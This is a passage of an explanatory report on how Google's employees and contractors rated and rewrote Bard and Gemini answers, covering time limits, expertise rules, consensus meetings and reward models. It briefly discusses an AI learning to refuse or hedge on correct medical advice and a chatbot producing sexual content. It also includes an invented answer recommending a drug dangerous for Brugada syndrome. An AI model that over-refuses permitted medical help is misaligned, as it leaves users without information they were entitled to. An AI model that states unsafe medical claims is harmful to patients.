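where each *P* is the estimated chance that raters would apply the label. Take two replies to a question about when the Eiffel Tower opened, with invented probabilities. "I'm not certain" might get 0.95 for sensible, 0.2 for specific and 0.1 for interesting, a total of 3.15. "It opened in 1889, for the World's Fair" might get 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, a total of 4.1, and would win. A reply with the wrong year would win too, unless the mistake lowered the estimates. Google had a reason to reward specific replies: a simple program that answered every question with "I don't know" scored 70% on sensibleness.

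Unlike ranking, rewriting let a person produce a reply that the model had not generated, such as one that gave the year and admitted some doubt about it.

Ratings can still change how a model writes. Google used LaMDA's predicted labels to pick 800,000 of 2.5 million conversation turns, then fine-tuned the model on them. RLHF has a more direct effect. *Gemini* reports a test on questions about images in which raters preferred a model trained with fine-tuning and RLHF to one trained with fine-tuning alone, by 0.223 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. But both methods select from existing text or text the model already produces, whereas a rewriter can introduce phrasing the model would rarely have used.

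LaMDA's crowdworkers also corrected answers. They decided whether each statement contained a claim that needed checking, looked the claim up, and could then rewrite the statement to include well-sourced facts. Google collected 40,000 annotated turns to train the model. In one example, after a search for Rafael Nadal's age, "He is 31 years old right now" becomes "He is 35 years old right now". In another, the untrained model's output includes the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne helped inspire Miró. His active years ended before her first solo exhibitions. The trained model searches for evidence, finds none, and replaces the claim with a statement that Gascoigne practised Japanese flower arrangement.

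Both corrections replace an unsupported claim with a supported one in the same assured tone. Training on many corrections like these should make a model right more often, but it would not teach the model to sound less sure when it might be wrong.

### Google's employees, February 2023

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had already asked employees to spend two to four hours helping to improve Bard. On 15 February 2023, Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who oversaw Search, emailed them a page of dos and don'ts. Google told them there that "Bard learns best by example" and that a thoughtful rewrite would "go a long way" towards improving it. CNBC reported the email the same day, and DP Tribune also carried the story, as *Google asks employees to rewrite Bard's bad responses* (2023).

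Google wanted the rewritten answers to be "polite, casual and approachable", written in the first person and in an "unopinionated, neutral tone". Goodwin's *Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot* also reports that employees had to avoid presumptions based on characteristics such as race, religion or political ideology. They could not describe Bard as a person, imply emotion or claim human-like experiences.

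Google asked employees to rewrite wrong answers on topics they "understand well", according to 9to5Google's *Google asking employees to help train Bard by rewriting wrong answers*. The contract raters had much less choice of subject. The incentives also differed. Employees could earn a badge for their internal profile, and the top ten contributors from one part of the company could give feedback to Raghavan directly. The coverage mentions no deadline for each answer.

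Google made an exception for answers that offered legal, medical or financial advice. Employees had to leave these unchanged and give them a "thumbs down", as they did with hateful or abusive answers. Goodwin connects this with what Google calls "your money or your life" topics, where bad information can do serious harm.

The exception could have affected Bard's caution in two ways. Employees wrote no model answers on these subjects, so Bard could not learn from them how a good answer about, say, blood pressure medication should sound. And if employees followed the rule literally, they gave a thumbs down to any answer that offered medical advice, even when the advice was correct. If Google used those ratings as a training signal, Bard would learn to avoid giving medical advice at all, and would hedge or decline to answer even without an instruction to add caveats.

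Whether this happened depends on what Google did with the feedback. Raghavan told employees that their participation would "help accelerate the model's training and test its load capacity". Nobody has reported how many employees took part or how many rewrites Google kept. Google also moved Bard from LaMDA to PaLM 2 within months, and later to Gemini. A rewrite from February 2023 could have affected the later models only if Google reused it to train them.

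### Accenture's writers

Accenture's team of about 120 people included writers, graphic designers and launch coordinators who produced Google's help pages. In January 2023, before Google announced Bard, they joined what they described as a top-secret project, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2023). They answered theoretical prompts and checked the facts in Bard's responses. The Alphabet Workers Union (2023) said many of them had transferred "overnight".

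The prompts ranged from poems to debugging code, and Alba reports that the job was to submit as many creative responses as possible each day. A daily count rewards speed, as the raters' deadlines did. But a hurried writer may add new mistakes that the model then learns to imitate, rather than missing ones it has already made, as a rater might.

These people wrote for a living, and they told Bloomberg that the work required research and creativity. Their experience writing help pages may have influenced Bard's tone. Help pages normally give plain instructions, such as "Select Settings, then Privacy", and rarely express doubt. If the writers answered factual prompts in the same way, they gave Bard examples of confident explanation. This is a guess, because the reports include none of their answers and no instructions about tone.

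Business Insider's *Google contractors who helped train the Bard AI chatbot vote to unionize* (2023) says that the workers lacked appropriate training or resources for the project. The union complained more narrowly that they lacked the resources to deal with obscene material that appeared irregularly among the prompts. That was a serious failing towards the workers, but it is weak evidence that their ordinary answers were poor. The workers also said they could skip certain tasks but risked penalties if they did.

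Accenture's American team did this work for only a few weeks. At least one person complained to human resources, and Accenture staff in Manila took over in February. Business Insider presents the transfer as a response to the complaint, but Bloomberg's earlier story reports both events without saying that one caused the other. The American writers therefore stopped at about the time Google sent its employees the instructions on tone. The staff in Manila may have had similar instructions, but the reports include no account from them.

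### Project Bulba

Scale AI's contractors helped to train Google's AI systems through a programme called Bulba. *Scale AI documents show Google extensively using ChatGPT* (Rollet, 2025), a Business Insider story, quotes the aim "Make it BETTER than GPT" in its headline. According to Windows Central's *To catch up with ChatGPT, Google reportedly cribbed OpenAI's homework*, Business Insider found that Scale's contractors had used ChatGPT to "train and improve" Bard.

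An aim like this can reward style more than accuracy. A reviewer can see good formatting, detail and interesting facts on a quick reading, but has to look up a fact to know whether it is true. Suppose a contractor earned a $1 bonus for each answer that beat ChatGPT's, and adding an interesting but unchecked fact raised the chance of winning from 50% to 70%. The fact would be worth an extra 20 cents on average. Checking it would earn nothing more unless the reviewer was likely to catch a mistake.

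The aim also made ChatGPT a standard for style. A contractor who saw ChatGPT use headings, bullet points and background facts would have good reason to use them too. Bard could have come to resemble ChatGPT in layout and level of detail even if nobody copied a sentence.

"Train and improve" could cover several practices. Google could have fine-tuned Bard on text that ChatGPT wrote. It could also have fine-tuned Bard only on human answers that beat ChatGPT's, or compared the two chatbots to decide what future examples should look like. In the last two cases, ChatGPT would have affected Bard's style even though people wrote every training example. Google could also have used comparisons only to measure how far Bard was behind.

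Google had already been accused of training Bard on ChatGPT's text. It denied this in March 2023, after a report in The Information, but 9to5Google pointed out that the denial did not firmly rule out earlier use. Some Google employees had apparently objected that such training would break OpenAI's terms, which barred customers from using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models. Comparing Bard's answers with a competitor's is easier to defend than training on the competitor's text. It may also explain why contract raters in mid-2023 saw an answer that opened with a phrase associated with GPT-4, since they could have been shown GPT-4's own answer for comparison. Rollet's report makes this more plausible, though it concerns a different contractor.

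ChatGPT's text could also have reached Google through contractors who cheated. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an Inc. magazine report on Scale's "Bulba Experts" programme, which was supposed to employ experts in relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, according to the internal documents, contributors filled it with spam that included gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT's writing. A former manager who reviewed contributors' work said that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them, and that Scale had once added 800 spammers to the team.

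Scale replied that Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies and that Scale had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. The documents partly support this, since they show supervisors looking for machine-written entries, but a former contributor and the former manager both described the controls as weak. The accounts don't establish how much spam reached Google, but they show that experts did not necessarily do the work on projects that required them.

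### A neutral tone can still sound certain

The instructions to Google's employees treat opinions and facts differently. The invented answers below show how.

| Question | Possible answer | "Unopinionated, neutral tone"? | Shows doubt or gives several views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is the better state, North or South Dakota? | "South Dakota, easily." | No | No |
| Which is the better state, North or South Dakota? | "People differ. Some prefer the Black Hills, others the open prairie." | Yes | Yes |
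| When did *Moonwalker* come out? | "It came out in 1983." (wrong) | Yes | No |
| When did *Moonwalker* come out? | "I think it was 1988, but I'm not certain." | Yes | Yes |

An employee who followed the instruction on tone would reject the first answer about the Dakotas and keep the second. Both answers about the film comply with that instruction, so it would give the employee no reason to prefer the one worded with doubt. Employees had to correct wrong facts on subjects they knew, and a good rewrite would change 1983 to 1988. But the natural correction, "It came out in 1988", is just as assertive as the mistake.

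Rewriters could have expressed doubt, since the first person makes it easy to write "I'm not sure" and the ban on implied emotion doesn't forbid it. But the published extracts contain no instruction to do so. The instructions therefore fit a chatbot that sets out several views on a political question and states a date without hedging.

The February instructions are better evidence of the style Google wanted than of how Bard acquired it. In 2023 Google asked for an "unopinionated, neutral tone", and its published approach to Gemini later made a similar promise to provide a range of viewpoints. Neutrality on opinions was therefore probably company policy and not a habit that the rewriters introduced. Google could have taught it through the employees' examples, safety training, or both. There is no comparable instruction that Bard should sound certain about facts. If the rewriters contributed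 to that certainty, they probably did so by replacing incorrect statements with corrections that were also stated plainly.

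## The December 2024 rule against skipping unfamiliar subjects

In December 2024, Google told contract raters at GlobalLogic to stop skipping Gemini prompts on subjects they did not know. In February 2023, it had asked employees to rewrite Bard's wrong answers on topics they understood well. TechCrunch saw the internal guidance for the December rule and reported it first, and other outlets repeated the wording.

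### The old and new wording

The quotations below are from Engadget's report.

| | Old guidance | New guidance |
|---|---|---|
| If the rater doesn't know the subject | Without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)", "please skip this task" | "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" |
| What to rate | Nothing | "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" |
| What to record | No instruction reported | A note that the rater lacks knowledge of the area |

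Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) gives the same wording. According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, raters could still skip a task, but only if it lacked essential information, such as the full prompt or response, or contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

The second ground may protect raters less than it seems to. Rachael Sawyer, the GlobalLogic subcontractor who worked on hateful and violent material, told Fraizer that she had decided not to sign a waiver about the risk to her mental health. GlobalLogic did not pursue the matter, but her working conditions stayed the same. Fraizer does not say whether this waiver was the consent form in the guidance.

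Even before the new rule made it compulsory, raters sometimes worked on subjects they had not studied. The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot*, published some months before the change, describes Hayes Hightower Cooper, a former English teaching assistant. One of his prompts asked about the weaknesses of different petri dishes for growing black mould. He rated answers on grammar, clarity and sensitivity, among other things, and he could judge grammar without knowing microbiology.

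The December 2024 rule came too late to explain why Bard sounded confident in 2023. Any effect it had on the chatbot's style would be in models that Google trained or selected afterwards.

### An answer about a rare heart condition

Techzine reports that raters sometimes had to review highly technical answers about rare diseases. Suppose a user with Brugada syndrome, a rare inherited heart rhythm disorder, asks Gemini how doctors treat it. Suppose the answer explains the condition in plain words under neat headings, mentions an implanted defibrillator, recommends seeing a cardiologist, and adds that a drug called flecainide can steady the heartbeat.

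That last claim is dangerous. Doctors prescribe flecainide for some other rhythm disorders, but it can trigger a life-threatening rhythm in people with Brugada syndrome. The answer also omits the warning that a fever can do the same.

| Quality | Can a lay rater judge it? | The invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Yes | Neat headings |
| Clarity | Yes | Plain words |
| Relevance | Mostly | Covers treatment, as the user asked |
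| Truthfulness | Only by looking up the right claim | Recommends a dangerous drug |
| Completeness | Rarely | Leaves out the warning about fever |

A lay rater who searched for flecainide alone would confirm that it treats abnormal heart rhythms and might stop there. Searching for the drug and the syndrome together would probably turn up the warning, but the rater would first need a reason to doubt the claim. The instruction to rate "the parts of the prompt you understand" does not help much, because the sentence about flecainide is easy to understand and the rater may not realise that judging it takes expertise.

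A lay rater would find the answer's caution just as hard to judge. If it had said that some heart drugs are unsafe for people with this condition, the rater could not tell whether that was an essential warning or a routine disclaimer.

Google's medical researchers had divided the work similarly. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, tested a general model, Flan-PaLM, and a version adapted for medicine, Med-PaLM, on 140 questions the public might ask. Clinicians judged whether answers matched the scientific consensus, contained errors, left out important information or could cause harm. Five people without medical training judged only whether the answers were helpful and addressed the question.

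The lay raters found 80.3% of Med-PaLM's answers helpful, against 60.6% of Flan-PaLM's. The clinicians also preferred Med-PaLM on most measures, and thought 5.9% of its answers could lead to harm, against 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's. But they found inappropriate or incorrect content in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers and 16.1% of Flan-PaLM's, a difference of only about four answers that could be chance. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM's answers were more detailed, so they left out less but had more room for mistakes. Lay ratings of helpfulness can therefore match clinicians' overall preference and still miss an increase in errors.

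Lay people do worse when they have to judge whether a medical answer is valid. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 96 people short answers from doctors and from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Participants called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, along with 87% of the AI answers that physicians had rated as low in accuracy and 81% of the doctors' answers. They gave their impressions without checking facts, and the low-accuracy group included answers that the physicians merely doubted.

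People judge medical advice better when the complaint is familiar. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about chatbot advice on five common problems. When the advice on heartburn was wrong, 76.5% disagreed that it was accurate, but only 41.7% disagreed with one wrong answer about chest pain. The researchers judged the advice's accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review. Even so, the results suggest that lay ratings are least reliable on subjects few people have heard of, like Brugada syndrome.

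### What could happen to the note

The effect of the new rule depends heavily on what Google did with the notes. Suppose raters score truthfulness from 1 to 5. Four lay raters give the Brugada answer 5, 5, 5 and 4, and each adds a note about their lack of knowledge. A cardiologist would give it 1. The table shows the average score under four ways of processing the ratings.

| Treatment of the note | Four lay raters and a cardiologist | Four lay raters only |
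|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 4.0 | 4.75 |
| Give ratings with a note a quarter of the normal weight | 2.9 | 4.75 |
| Drop truthfulness scores that carry a note | 1.0 | No score |
| Send the answer to a specialist and use only that score | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Giving the lay ratings less weight helps only if someone better informed has also rated the answer. If all the raters are lay people, their weights shrink equally and the average stays at 4.75. Dropping their truthfulness scores leaves the answer without one, but at least Google would know that nobody qualified had checked it. In both cases Google could still use the lay raters' scores for format and clarity.

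When a rater compares two answers about Brugada syndrome side by side and prefers the clearer one, that preference applies to the whole answer, including the parts the rater doesn't understand. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models, avoided this problem by having annotators judge whether each answer was correct as well as which they preferred. If only one answer was correct, it counted as the better one, whatever the annotator preferred. This works only if the annotators can recognise a correct answer, and the project used human experts.

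*LaMDA* describes one way Google has handled raters' doubt. Crowdworkers judging a reply's quality could answer "yes", "no" or "maybe". Only "yes" counted in the reply's favour, and at least three of five workers had to choose it. Workers looked up factual claims unless three of them already knew the claim to be true. Under that procedure, they would have looked up the claim about flecainide, because lay raters would not have known it. But *LaMDA* dates from 2022 and does not show how Google processed Gemini ratings in 2024.

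Free-text notes take more work to process than a "maybe", but software can analyse them. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, required annotators to explain every judgement. A language model flagged vague or poor explanations, and the researchers reviewed the annotators whose explanations it flagged most often. If they confirmed that someone's work was poor, they removed all of that person's annotations. Google could have used a similar system to find notes about missing expertise. A badly designed system might penalise raters for admitting ignorance, which would teach them to leave such notes out.

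The press reports do not reveal which method Google used, or whether anyone read the notes.

### "Someone better"

One contractor objected in internal correspondence that the point of skipping had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". The objection is strong if skipped tasks eventually reached a qualified rater, but the reports do not specify where they went.

The old rule could have been slow and expensive if skipped tasks went to the next available rater. Suppose one rater in 50 knows enough cardiology to judge the Brugada answer, and the system picks raters at random. On average, 49 people would skip the task before a qualified one received it. At half a minute each, the skips would use about 25 minutes of paid time. Some specialised answers might never get a rating, and Google would then know least about Gemini's quality on the hardest subjects. Raters could also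 have used the rule to avoid difficult work. Any of these problems could have prompted the change, but Google has not given its reasons. Android Authority said the change looked like a lowering of standards "in an effort to process more data".

Google could have kept the option to skip and matched prompts to raters' qualifications, since GlobalLogic already employed people with advanced degrees. *ProfBench* (2025), a set of professional tasks for testing AI models, shows what careful matching involves. Annotators had to pass a test in their own field before they joined, and had an average of more than five years' experience after their highest degree. Reviewers with experience in the field approved each stage of the work. But the project needed 38 annotators for 80 tasks. Google could hardly have done this for every Gemini rating, but it could have for medical answers that lay raters had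 marked with a note.

### Google's replies

Techzine reported that Google did not respond before TechCrunch first published its story. Google later sent statements to TechCrunch and Engadget, in which it repeated that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. A spokesperson told Engadget that the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters should rate only the parts they understand.

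Google's reply fits the wording of the rule, and a lay rater can report a broken table in an answer about cardiology. But GlobalLogic's raters also assessed truthfulness. The reply is sound if raters could leave that score blank, or if Google discarded it when they added a note, but lay raters had to guess if the form required a score.

Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, an automated test of factual accuracy that it released the same week. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) describes 1,719 examples, 29% of them medical. Each contains a document, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. Three AI models from different companies judge whether the answer addresses the request and whether the document supports every claim in it.

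FACTS Grounding would not have caught the mistake about flecainide if Gemini had answered from memory, as it might when a user supplies no document. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that the test does not measure general knowledge of the world, and they removed requests that needed specialist knowledge. One medical example asks for a summary of a study of pregnancy outcomes in women over 40, and a careful lay reader could check that summary against the text. The test therefore covers work that lay raters could do with enough time, but not the specialised judgements that the new rule required of them.

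The AI judges also made mistakes when Jacovi and colleagues tested them on 402 answers with known labels. With the best instructions for each model, the three judges wrongly accepted 32%, 45% and 56% of the answers that the documents did not fully support. Averaging their verdicts reduces the influence of any one judge but does not remove errors they share.

A year later, Google filled part of the gap with *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which added tests of answers from memory, answers found by searching, and answers about images. The memory test consists of questions about single facts that appear in Wikipedia. It could include a question about a drug's risks, but it would not show whether a long answer about treatment had left out an important warning.

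### Thirty minutes to compare Gemini with Claude

Later that December, TechCrunch reported that contractors were comparing Gemini's answers with those of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The contractors had up to 30 minutes for each prompt. Digital Watch's *Google tests Gemini AI against Anthropic’s Claude* lists truthfulness and verbosity among the criteria, and The Decoder also mentions comprehensiveness. The reports do not say whether raters rated long answers higher or lower.

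The contractors worked out that they were rating Claude when references to it appeared on Google's platform, including an answer that named Claude and Anthropic. According to Techzine's *Google uses Anthropic’s Claude to improve Gemini AI*, some of them thought Claude was stricter about safety. Claude had refused one prompt, while one of Gemini's answers included nudity and bondage, which a contractor considered a serious safety violation. A refusal like Claude's could score well on truthfulness because it contains no false claims, but it would score badly on comprehensiveness.

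Anthropic's terms bar customers from using Claude to train competing models without its approval. Google, a major investor in Anthropic, would not say whether it had permission to use Claude in these tests. Its spokesperson Shira McNamara said Google compared models' outputs for evaluation but denied that it had used Anthropic's models to train Gemini.

Deadlines varied greatly between projects. The 30-minute limit would be enough to compare two detailed answers, a task estimated earlier at about 18 minutes, but Bard's raters had as little as three minutes in 2023. Another worker's limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, according to casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Mariangela Mihai, an anthropologist who worked on Gemini, told The Christian Science Monitor that she and a team of four got through 12,000 prompts in four days. If four people shared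 them equally and worked eight hours a day, each prompt took about 38 seconds.

A lay rater would have a fair chance of finding the warning about flecainide in half an hour, but almost none in 38 seconds. It is unclear from the reports whether the rule against skipping applied to the comparisons with Claude, or how much time raters had for the specialised prompts they could no longer skip.

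## GlobalLogic raters' accounts of Gemini, 2024 to 2025

The fullest accounts of work on Gemini appeared in September 2025, nine months after Google told GlobalLogic's raters to stop skipping tasks on unfamiliar subjects. The Guardian interviewed ten current and former workers, and WIRED interviewed eight. The workers described shrinking time limits, questions that required expertise they didn't have, and meetings in which raters had to settle their disagreements. WIRED also saw internal documents suggesting that the raters were training an AI system to do their job.

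### Which workers, and which products

GlobalLogic's raters moved between Google products. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) summarises WIRED's findings about people who rated, rewrote and tested answers from both Gemini and AI Overviews. Some of the Guardian's material concerns Magi, which the newspaper describes as a shopping search project. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes it more broadly, as Google's effort to add AI replies to search results. Accounts of work on Magi or AI Overviews are good evidence of how GlobalLogic managed its raters, but only indirect evidence about the chatbot.

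The accounts also share sources. Rachael Sawyer, who moderated Gemini's output, spoke to both the Guardian and Fraizer. Ricardo Levario, a former teacher who became a super rater, appears in reports by Bloomberg, Fraizer and WIRED. Andrew Lauzon, another super rater, spoke to WIRED, and the union's survey report quotes an interview he gave elsewhere. All three supported the union campaign. Their testimony may well be accurate, but Levario is only one witness even though three articles quote him.

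### From 30 minutes to 15

The reported limits varied with the work.

| Work | Product | Time for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, checking and rating answers of about 500 words | Google's AI answers | 30 minutes, later 15 |
| Moderating violent, sexual or hateful material | Gemini | 10 minutes |
| Fact-checking | A Google project the worker did not name | 5 minutes |
| Editing answers on health and other subjects | Magi | No figure, but supervisors pressed for speed |

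The Guardian reported the limits for the first two kinds of work. A worker at Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about the five-minute limit and said the company monitored it closely.

At the reading and checking speeds assumed for the Civil War answer, a rater needs about 14 minutes to read a 500-word answer and check its 12 claims, so the new 15-minute limit is just enough for one such answer. Comparing two, with 19 different claims between them, takes about 23 minutes. The old limit allowed that, but under the new one the rater could read both answers and check only about ten of the claims. In five minutes, a rater could read one answer and check two of its 12 claims.

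Even the shortest of these limits is longer than some that Bard's raters reported in 2023. But some GlobalLogic workers got through tasks much faster. In a statement that seven others also signed, one Gemini worker described "a thousand tasks a day", according to The Christian Science Monitor. Over eight hours, that is 29 seconds per task. Nobody could read and rate a 500-word answer in that time, so the tasks must have been much smaller, such as labelling a single prompt, or the workers rated answers without reading them.

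Supervisors pressed raters to work quickly. One told the rater on Magi to "just get the numbers done". Another Digitive worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the man in charge of rating projects for Google had warned staff at a meeting to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the project. If that account is right, GlobalLogic was cutting the time for each task partly to win business from Google, and Google could have received hurried ratings without asking for a shorter deadline.

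### Chemotherapy, astrophysics and ginkgo

The rater on Magi had no medical training, but one of her tasks concerned chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She told the Guardian that she pictured someone newly diagnosed "googling what I'm editing", as Tangermann reports in *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*. A super rater told the newspaper he had to check the accuracy of answers about astrophysics and maths, subjects he knew nothing about.

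She described the work as "editing", and an editor can introduce a mistake as well as miss one. Doctors often give the drug cisplatin before surgery for bladder cancer that has grown into the muscle, but usually avoid it in patients with poor kidney function. An editor who did not know this might cut the exception to make the answer clearer, which would make it more assertive and less safe. In February 2023 Google had told its own employees not to edit Bard's medical answers and to give them a thumbs down. The contractor's task was on a different product, but it suggests that Google did not apply that precaution to all its AI work.

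A GlobalLogic worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters wanted experts in specific areas of biology, but that staff with and without advanced degrees did the same work on all but one task. Allison Harbin, who has a doctorate in English and worked on Gemini, told The Christian Science Monitor that Reddit comments and YouTube videos counted as valid sources.

Raters can also misidentify errors. A worker in Arkansas, employed through the subcontractor Cynet, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a model had suggested ginkgo to control tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements caused by some psychiatric drugs. The worker called this "completely false", but a clinical trial found that a ginkgo extract reduced the symptoms, and American neurologists' guidelines list it as a possible treatment. The model may still have overstated the evidence, and the worker was right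 to worry about people treating themselves. But if the rater marked the suggestion as simply false, a model that learned from the rating would become less accurate about this treatment.

In an interview with the media organisation More Perfect Union, which AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote, Lauzon said GlobalLogic told raters who did not know a subject to "just ask Gemini" and finish in five minutes instead of spending an hour on research. The company wanted as many data points as possible.

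Asking Gemini again is a poor way to check its own answers. Suppose Gemini gives a wrong date and repeats it seven times out of ten when a rater asks again. In those seven cases the rater will record the date as correct, and will probably feel surer of it than before. Asking again works better if Gemini searches the web the second time and cites a page that the rater can open, but reading that page takes time too.

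AWU-CWA and TechEquity connect Lauzon's account with research on "model collapse", the loss of quality in models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text. That research would apply if raters pasted Gemini's text into their rewrites. If they only used Gemini to choose a score, the more immediate danger is that the rating is no longer an independent check on the model.

### How consensus meetings removed disagreement

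After a rater submitted a rating, GlobalLogic gave the same task to another. If the two disagreed, they held a consensus meeting to settle on an answer. One worker told the Guardian that in practice the more domineering person got the other to change their rating.

Such meetings can improve a rating. If one rater misremembers when *Moonwalker* came out and the other has found a page giving the date as 1988, a short conversation should correct the mistake. But raters also disagree about questions that no source can settle. Hayes Hightower Cooper, the former English teaching assistant, told The Christian Science Monitor about a question about whether Rohit Sharma or Virat Kohli was the better cricketer. Gemini first chose Sharma for his batting average, then Kohli for the matches he had won.

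Suppose two raters compare an answer that picks Kohli with one that explains how the choice depends on the statistic. One rater prefers the clear verdict and the other prefers the explanation. Google can see this disagreement if it keeps both ratings, but if the first rater wins the argument and both submit the same preference, the record suggests that both raters wanted a verdict.

A reward model trained on such records would learn an exaggerated preference. Many reward models treat the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B as

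*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)),

where *d* is the difference between the scores the model gives the two answers. If raters working alone choose the verdict 60% of the time, the model should learn a difference of about 0.4. If the raters who like verdicts also tend to win the meetings, so that 95% of the final records favour the verdict, the difference rises to about 2.9. Training the chatbot on those scores would push it much harder towards giving verdicts.

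The same process could make Gemini more guarded. If the most forceful raters preferred answers that gave several viewpoints, the meetings would exaggerate that preference. The Guardian's source did not say which answers those raters preferred, so the account is evidence that the meetings erased records of doubt, but not that confident answers scored higher.

Google researchers Korn and Welty (2026) describe this loss of information in *Building better AI benchmarks*. Two comments can have the same majority label, such as "toxic", even though raters agree much more strongly about one than the other. Korn and Welty simulated thousands of ways to divide a rating budget, using data that included 107,620 social media comments. Rating more items helped more with matching the majority vote, while adding raters helped more with capturing the range of opinion, and reliable results often needed more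 than ten raters per item. Their work concerns tests of AI models, not GlobalLogic's procedures, but by their standard two raters are too few to measure disagreement on a subjective question, and making them agree removes what little disagreement they recorded.

Google could have avoided most of the problem by storing each rater's first choice along with the final one, but no public account shows whether it did.

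The accuracy target may have added to the pressure to agree. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters had to be 97% accurate, measured against written guidance that did not cover the wide range of answers they saw. Fraizer reports the same target for content moderators, whom GlobalLogic had also forbidden to ask each other too many questions. If GlobalLogic counts the accepted label as correct, a rater who honestly disagrees with it in five of 100 tasks scores 95% and misses the target. The safest approach is then to predict what other raters will choose, which hides disagreement before any meeting takes place.

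Harbin told The Christian Science Monitor that when GlobalLogic staff disagreed about how to word an answer to questions such as "Why is the rapidly aging population in Asia a bad thing?", other people had the final say. They also had the final say on Gemini's ethics, and she stressed that they were not ethicists. Such rulings can keep answers consistent with Google's policy of neutrality, but they also make the chatbot's answer depend on one person's judgement. If Google sees only the approved wording, it cannot tell how many people objected.

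### Repeating a user's hateful text

In 2025 raters on Gemini received a new guideline under which repeating a slur from the user's prompt no longer counted as a safety violation. Gemini was still not allowed to introduce a slur. The same distinction applied to other harmful material. Sawyer told the Guardian that answers which would have failed a year earlier had become acceptable.

Google replied that its policy on hate speech had not changed. That could be true even if Sawyer described her instructions correctly, because a company can change what raters have to report without changing its policy on what the chatbot should produce. A useful answer may need to repeat abusive words, for example when a user pastes in a message and asks for a translation, or asks whether a post breaks a forum's rules. A rater who marks every slur as a violation would penalise that answer. But the guideline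 as reported did not depend on the user's purpose, so it would also let Gemini repeat a slur for someone who wanted to see the chatbot use it.

If Google trained Gemini on these ratings, the change should have made it less likely to refuse or add a warning when a user supplied hateful text. It would have had little effect on whether Gemini picked a side in a political argument or stated a doubtful date as fact. The new guideline shows that Google or GlobalLogic could make raters accept behaviour they had previously rejected, even if their own views had not changed. A shift in Gemini's ratings during 2025 might therefore reflect new rules rather than a change in the chatbot's quality.

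Moderators worked under particular strain. Sawyer told the Guardian that her job title and description had not mentioned moderation, and that nobody asked her to sign a consent form when she started. She had ten minutes for each task, which left little time to recover from one disturbing item before the next.

### How many raters, and what they earned

GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 super raters, according to Goreja's summary of WIRED. The Alphabet Workers Union counted only about 1,800 raters in early 2025, including generalists. WIRED's number may be the total hired over two years, or WIRED may use "super rater" for both grades.

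The pay figures also appear to conflict.

| Source | Workers | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| WIRED, summarised by Goreja | Super raters employed directly by GlobalLogic | $28–32 |
| WIRED, summarised by Goreja | Super raters employed by subcontractors | $18–22 |
| The Guardian, summarised by Tangermann | GlobalLogic's raters generally | $16–21 |
| The raters' own survey | Super raters | $20–30, average $21.85 |
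| The raters' own survey | Generalist raters without a promotion | $16–19.57, average $17.47 |

The Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* publishes the raters' figures and explains much of the difference. Some super raters hired in 2023 started at $28 to $32 an hour, and later recruits earned less. Super raters' pay averaged $21.85 in a range from $20 to $30, so most were near the bottom. WIRED's higher figure therefore probably describes the early recruits. Fraizer reports that subcontracted workers earned about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages, and two-thirds of $28 to $32 is roughly $19 to $21, close to WIRED's lower figure.

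The letter warned that experienced people were turning down jobs as editors and reviewers because the extra responsibility brought little or no extra money, and 70% of those who had been promoted received no raise. If the best raters declined to review other people's work, GlobalLogic would have caught fewer mistakes, though low pay does not prove that the ratings were poor.

### Training an automatic rater

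The internal documents that WIRED saw suggested that GlobalLogic was using its raters to train a Google AI system to rate answers by itself. A Digitive worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity, "We've rated AI tasks that were literally about rating AI tasks". This worker was also on a Google project, but did not say whether it was the one in WIRED's documents.

Raters can train an automatic rater by labeling answers, so that it learns to predict the labels, or by checking its ratings and explanations. In either case, its quality depends on the quality of the raters' work. If it were trained on the results of consensus meetings, it would learn the agreed labels but not the arguments behind them.

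The usual test of an automatic rater could hide this, because it measures how frequently the rater agrees with a single accepted human label. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on each of 100 pairs of answers, and the accepted label always follows the majority. A system that always chooses the majority's favourite would score 100% and look more reliable than the people who trained it, although four people in ten would disagree with each of its choices.

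Google told the Guardian that ratings do not directly affect its models, but a system that learned from the raters could bring their habits into Gemini's training even after they lost their jobs. WIRED's documents do not show that Google used the system this way.

### The layoffs of August 2025

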